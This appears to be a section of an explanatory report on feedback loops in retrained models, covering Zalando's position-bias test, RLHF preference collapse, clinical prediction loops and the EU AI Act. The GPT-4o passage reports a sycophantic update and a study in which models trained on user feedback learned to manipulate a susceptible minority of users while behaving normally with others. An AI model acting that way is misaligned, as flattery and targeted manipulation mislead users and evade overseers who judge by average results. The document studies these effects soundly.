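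One way to test for a click loop is to weaken it and see what changes. Zalando, a European online clothing retailer, did this on its website by correcting for position in the model that ranks its products. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*. They expected position bias to make popular products look more popular in the click data than they really are, because those products usually appear near the top.

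The existing model had no correction for position. It predicted whether a customer would click on a product, buy it or take some other positive action. Its training data came from 250 million shopping sessions by 71 million customers in 25 markets. The researchers added a small separate component that received only the product's position on the page. During training, this component could account for clicks caused by position, leaving the rest of the model to learn what customers wanted. When the model ranked products for customers, the component received the same default position for every product.

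The position component could also absorb some of the effect of product quality, since better products tend to appear near the top. To limit this, the researchers penalised large position effects during training and compared several penalty strengths on records from the following day. The table shows the changes from the existing model. Popularity is the average number of recent interactions with the six highest-ranked products. The relevance score gives more weight to interactions in positions that fewer people see.

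| Ranking | Change in popularity | Change in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with the strongest penalty of the three | −4.3% | +0.2% |
| Correction with a penalty ten times weaker | −8.7% | −1.4% |
| Correction with a penalty 100 times weaker | −14.7% | −2.7% |
| Most popular products first | +129.1% | −14.8% |
| Random order | −48.2% | −27.1% |

Lower popularity is not an improvement in itself, since a random order reduces it most. The researchers chose the strongest penalty because it reduced popularity without making the ranking less relevant. (The 0.2% gain in relevance was not statistically significant.)

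They then divided customers equally between the old and new models for several weeks. With the new model, the average popularity of the top six products was 5.7% lower, and that of the top 84 was 2.9% lower. Customers' interactions also spread over more products. The number of products that accounted for the top 10% of interactions rose by 3.1%, while the number that accounted for 90% rose by only 0.5%.

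The researchers found no statistically significant change in customer engagement or financial results, including the value of goods sold after returns. They don't report how small a loss the test could have detected, and even a fraction of a percent could matter to a large retailer. But spreading attention more evenly clearly didn't cause a large loss. The live test of position dropout described earlier also found no significant change in user activity.

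Because the test compared two models at the same time, seasons and fashions can't explain the difference. The test is good evidence that an uncorrected model gave popular products extra attention on a working website, but weaker evidence about what happens over many rounds of training. After Zalando gave the new model to everyone, the skew in product popularity fell by 2.5%. Dzhoha and colleagues say this comparison is not rigorous, since traffic, customer behaviour and the range of products also changed from day to day.

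### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots can learn from ratings much as search engines learn from clicks. ChatGPT, for example, lets users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are more informative than clicks because the user has usually read the answer. But they measure whether the user liked the answer, which is only a proxy for whether it was accurate or helpful.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two posts explaining what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

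OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score highly on several combined reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

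This evidence is unusually direct because OpenAI, which built the system, says that it used user ratings in training and that they probably affected the outputs. But the update also included other changes, such as newer data and different use of the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

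The tests before release had the same weakness as testing a cost model against costs. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but this was to be expected because it had been trained to please them. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. The company has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

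In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes even preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and so did the models trained to predict such preferences.

Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Retraining a model on such ratings would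 therefore tend to make it more sycophantic, although the experiments did not include any retraining.

This kind of training may also lead a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Average results could easily hide this. However, the users were simulated, and there is no public evidence that the GPT-4o update did the same.

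### Majority tastes in preference training

Flattery can please each user separately, but users sometimes want different answers to the same question. Some prefer short answers, and others want every detail. If a model can't distinguish these users, preference training can make the style preferred by a small majority of users appear in a large majority of the model's answers.

In the usual method, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r such that

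P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 55% of people prefer A, the difference in scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is usually written β. If this training reaches its optimum, the odds of giving answer A instead of B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = old odds × (55/45)^(1/β)

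Suppose the original model gives each answer half the time. After training, it gives A 55% of the time with β = 1, which matches people's preferences, 88% with β = 0.1, and 98% with β = 0.05. A single round of training with β = 0.1 enlarges the majority as much as ten rounds of retraining did in the search example. Jiancong Xiao, Ziniu Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. They propose a different penalty that makes the model give each answer as often as people prefer it.

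Matching the proportions of people's preferences is not always desirable. If 55% of people prefer a correct answer and 45% prefer a wrong one, the model should give the correct answer every time. Always giving the more popular answer is harder to defend when both answers are acceptable, or when people disagree about politics or values.

Tests of real models show a similar concentration. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues put questions from US opinion polls to nine language models. One OpenAI model, since retired, had been trained with human feedback and assigned a probability of more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden, although the American public was divided. It differed in other ways from models trained without human feedback, so the comparison doesn't prove that the feedback caused the concentration.

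People who provide ratings may also differ from other users, just as respondents to the Facebook vaccine survey differed from other Americans. Paid annotators have their own biases.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Souradip Chakraborty, Jiahao Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences, then trained the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it served worst. This improved results for minority groups by more than 33% compared with training on a single reward model, without making results worse for the majority. The groups in these experiments had clearly different preferences, such as for short or positive answers. In a working chatbot, developers would first have to find the groups from the ratings, and a group whose members seldom rate anything would be hard to find.

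## How a medical prediction alters the records used to retrain it

Hospitals use predictions to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes what happens to patients. Developers may then retrain the model on records of outcomes after treatment. In this feedback loop, a prediction can help prevent the outcome it forecasts or help cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient will be readmitted to hospital. A nurse follows up, the patient stays well, and the warning looks like a false alarm. But if doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, even a mistaken prediction can come true.

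### When successful treatment hides the risk

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a dangerous complication. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and treatment halves the risk. The complication then affects 150 patients instead of 300, so the records show a rate of 15%. Developers retrain the model on these records, and it predicts 15% for the next 1,000 similar patients. Because 15% is below the threshold, doctors don't treat them, and 300 have the complication.

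The prediction of 15% was correct for patients who receive the treatment. The mistake was to use it to decide who needs the treatment.

If developers retrain the model on only the latest records each time, it alternates between flagging these patients and missing them, and an average of 225 per 1,000 have the complication. Keeping all past records lowers that number only a little, to 200 per 1,000. The recorded rate then stays around 20%, and doctors treat these patients in about two out of three rounds.

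The loop can also affect groups differently. Suppose doctors act on every alert for group A but ignore alerts for group B. Only group A's recorded risk falls to 15%, so the retrained model stops flagging group A but continues to flag group B. Doctors still ignore group B's alerts, so now neither group gets the treatment.

### When a poor prognosis leads to less treatment

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. Retrained on records of these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If the technology has meanwhile improved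 enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

Doctors can create the same problem without a model, by withdrawing treatment they consider futile and then taking the patient's death as proof that they were right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that a model trained on such deaths could make the problem worse.

Predictions can also affect who receives a diagnosis. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, two groups were equally ill, but the clinic invited only group A for check-ups. If those check-ups find every remaining case, group A's recorded rate rises from 18% to the true 20%, while group B's stays at 12%. The next model will predict an even lower risk for group B relative to group A. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* warns that unequal diagnosis rates can widen disparities in diagnosis and treatment over time.

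### Higher accuracy with worse outcomes

A model can harm patients even as its measured accuracy improves, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

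The table adds invented numbers to this example, with equally many patients of each type.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC rises because the new policy widens the difference in survival between the two types of patient. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

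Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it, and harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy. They analyse a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and they now treat only one of the two groups defined by the feature. In this setting, the change in AUC shows whether the model did harm, but interpreting it requires knowing the old policy and which group doctors now treat.

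| Patients treated under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those expected to do well | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those expected to do badly | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those expected to do badly | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row describes most early-warning systems. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of a complication and 1,000 others have a 10% risk. If doctors start treating the higher-risk group and halve its risk, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, even though 150 people avoid the complication. A hospital might then withdraw the model because its AUC fell. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect of treatment could in principle explain a low AUC in outside tests, such as Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis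 Model.

Calibration has a similar problem. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. For example, if a model correctly predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk, the observed rate falls to 15% and the prediction no longer matches it.

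Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, in which the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects. But in real hospitals, doctors usually treated some patients and not others before a model was introduced, and models use many features, so the table may not hold there. The researchers recommend it only for examining models that hospitals adopted without a proper trial.

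### Simulations of repeated retraining

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-confirming loop using 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients in these records died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the label from survival to death, as if the patient had died after receiving palliative care instead of treatment. They then retrained the model and reset its threshold to target false alarms in 20% of survivors.

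In one experiment with 50 updates, the false positive rate on separate test patients kept rising while the AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but training on survivors wrongly recorded as deaths made it score more survivors above the threshold. Regular updates improved the model when there was no feedback, but with feedback, a model that the researchers never updated did better than one they kept updating. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier work had recommended it for adapting to a new records system.

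Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. If doctors always trusted a model with a 20% false positive rate, 18% of all patients would die unnecessarily in the first round, raising mortality from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would almost certainly notice. The false positive rate generally rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model only some of the time.

A follow-up by the same group, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warns that a model could eventually predict its own earlier outputs instead of patients' outcomes.

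Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite case, in which alerts save lives. They used data on 130,000 patients from hospitals in New York and Boston. For the retraining experiment, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For some patients whom the model had correctly flagged, they changed the label from death to survival, then retrained the model.

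Even when alerts saved only 5% of these patients, the model's AUC after one round of retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if alerts had no effect on patients. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, 73% of survivors had a false alarm instead of 56%. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, like the model that predicted 15%.

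Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss. The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive would die because doctors neglected them. If about 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data, these deaths change almost as many labels as the prevented deaths do. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired models even with little or no neglect.

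A model can also affect the training data for other models. When the researchers simulated alerts for kidney injury, preventing some injuries also prevented some later deaths. A new model trained to predict death then had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63 if the alerts prevented 5% of the injuries they correctly predicted, and 0.54 if they prevented half. The journal version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), concludes that no method of updating models seems to always maintain their performance.

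### Evidence from working hospitals

Real hospitals provide some evidence that warnings change recorded outcomes. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* describes a hospital where adverse events, such as deaths and unexpected transfers to intensive care, fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of stays after it introduced an electronic warning score. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

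In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. For 100 consecutive alerts, they surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

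The researchers used these observations to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation. They estimated that the loop would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes would add up. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch's performance assumed that alerts prevented 10% of the outcomes they correctly predicted. That is twice the lowest rate in Vaid and colleagues' simulations, yet the damage was much smaller, so the results evidently depend on the model, the data and the other assumptions. Neither hospital study followed a working model through several rounds of actual retraining.

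### How clinical loops differ from click loops

Treatment changes a patient's outcome, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it. A search engine changes its data by deciding which results people see, but moving a result down the page doesn't usually change its relevance, and developers can move it back up and see who clicks.

The two loops also tend to push predictions in different directions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models both with one equation:

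average outcome = s + β × prediction

Here s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the model's influence. For clicks or viewing time, β is usually positive, because people see more of what the system expects them to like. For an effective treatment aimed at high-risk patients, it is negative. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining settles at

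prediction = s / (1 − β)

Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes, but each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing by making the video more prominent. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 minutes. Now suppose patients have a 30% risk without treatment, and doctors treat them more intensively the higher their predicted risk, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. Successive predictions are 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and they settle at 20%. The predictions in the threshold example kept alternating because doctors treated either everyone or nobody.

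If β is the same for everyone, the predictions settle in the same order as s, but if β varies between patients, the order can change. A patient with an untreated risk of 30% who responds this well to treatment ends up with a predicted risk of 20%, below a patient with an untreated risk of 25% whom treatment doesn't help. The retrained model then gives lower priority to the patient who needs treatment and would benefit from it.

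Hardt also shows how to recover s, the untreated risk, from three successive models. In the example, the prediction first falls by 15 points and then rises by 7.5, so β is 7.5/(−15), or −0.5. Then s is 15% + 0.5 × 30%, or 30%. The method doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone, but it works only if the response stays the same and is proportional to the prediction. For the threshold example's predictions of 30%, 15% and 30%, the formula gives 45%.

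### Recording the model's influence

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording every prediction that doctors act on, so that developers can tell which outcomes the model may have changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But the records don't show what would have happened if doctors had acted differently. If doctors treated all 1,000 flagged patients, even a perfect record would contain no untreated patients with the same risk.

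Developers could leave flagged patients out of the new training data. This was the most effective remedy in Adam and colleagues' simulations, but it removes many of the patients who are most likely to fall ill. In Vaid and colleagues' retraining simulations, neither removing patients nor adding an input that recorded the model's influence fully restored specificity.

Colacci and colleagues tested a different version, which removed only the flagged patients who stayed well, and found that it may help. In the example of 1,000 patients, however, it would remove 850 and leave 150, all of whom had the complication. A model trained on these records would predict a risk of almost 100% for similar patients, although its AUC could still be high.

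### Holding out some decisions

A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random 100 of the 1,000 patients. If doctors then didn't treat those patients, about 30 would have the complication, and the typical error of the estimated risk would be 4.6 percentage points. That is probably enough to show that the untreated risk is above 20%. But about 15 of those patients would have a complication that treatment could have prevented, whereas a search engine that shows random results loses only a few clicks.

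A hospital that knows the treatment works can't justify withholding it to get cleaner training data. Hiding only the alert would still let doctors treat anyone they are worried about, but the alert is meant to find patients they would miss. Adam and colleagues also doubt that clinics would accept randomised decisions, because doctors might lose trust in a system that treated two similar patients differently.

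Random allocation is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial directly tests whether the model benefits patients, which measuring its accuracy can't do. If a hospital can't introduce a model everywhere at once, it could choose the first wards at random without delaying the introduction. Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials can be expensive and take years, that they are sometimes unethical, and that the model or medical practice may have changed by the time the results arrive.

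### Predicting the outcome without treatment

Developers can also train a model to predict what would happen under a specified treatment decision. For the 1,000 patients, it should predict a risk of 30% without treatment and 15% with it. Doctors can use the prediction without treatment to see who is at risk, and the difference between the two predictions to see who would benefit from treatment. Both numbers matter because in the radiotherapy example, the patients with the worst prognosis gained 20 points from treatment, and the others gained nothing.

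These risks are difficult to estimate from ordinary records because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat 900 of the 1,000 patients and leave out 100 who look healthier and have a risk of 10%. Treatment lowers the risk for the 900 from 32% to 16%. A simple comparison of the two groups would make treatment appear to raise the risk from 10% to 16%. Developers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for something a doctor noticed and never wrote down. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider data from randomised trials ideal for training these models.

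Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* that a model's influence on its own data can also seriously bias the performance estimates used to monitor it. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article takes effect on the latest dates that the European Commission proposed for Article 10.

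The Act doesn't specify which measures are appropriate. It clearly covers a model that updates itself in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a manufacturer that sells a fixed model and later trains a new version on its customers' records. The reference to biased outputs fits the self-confirming loop better than the self-correcting one. In the self-correcting example of 1,000 patients, the original prediction of 30% was correct, and the records became misleading because the treatment worked.
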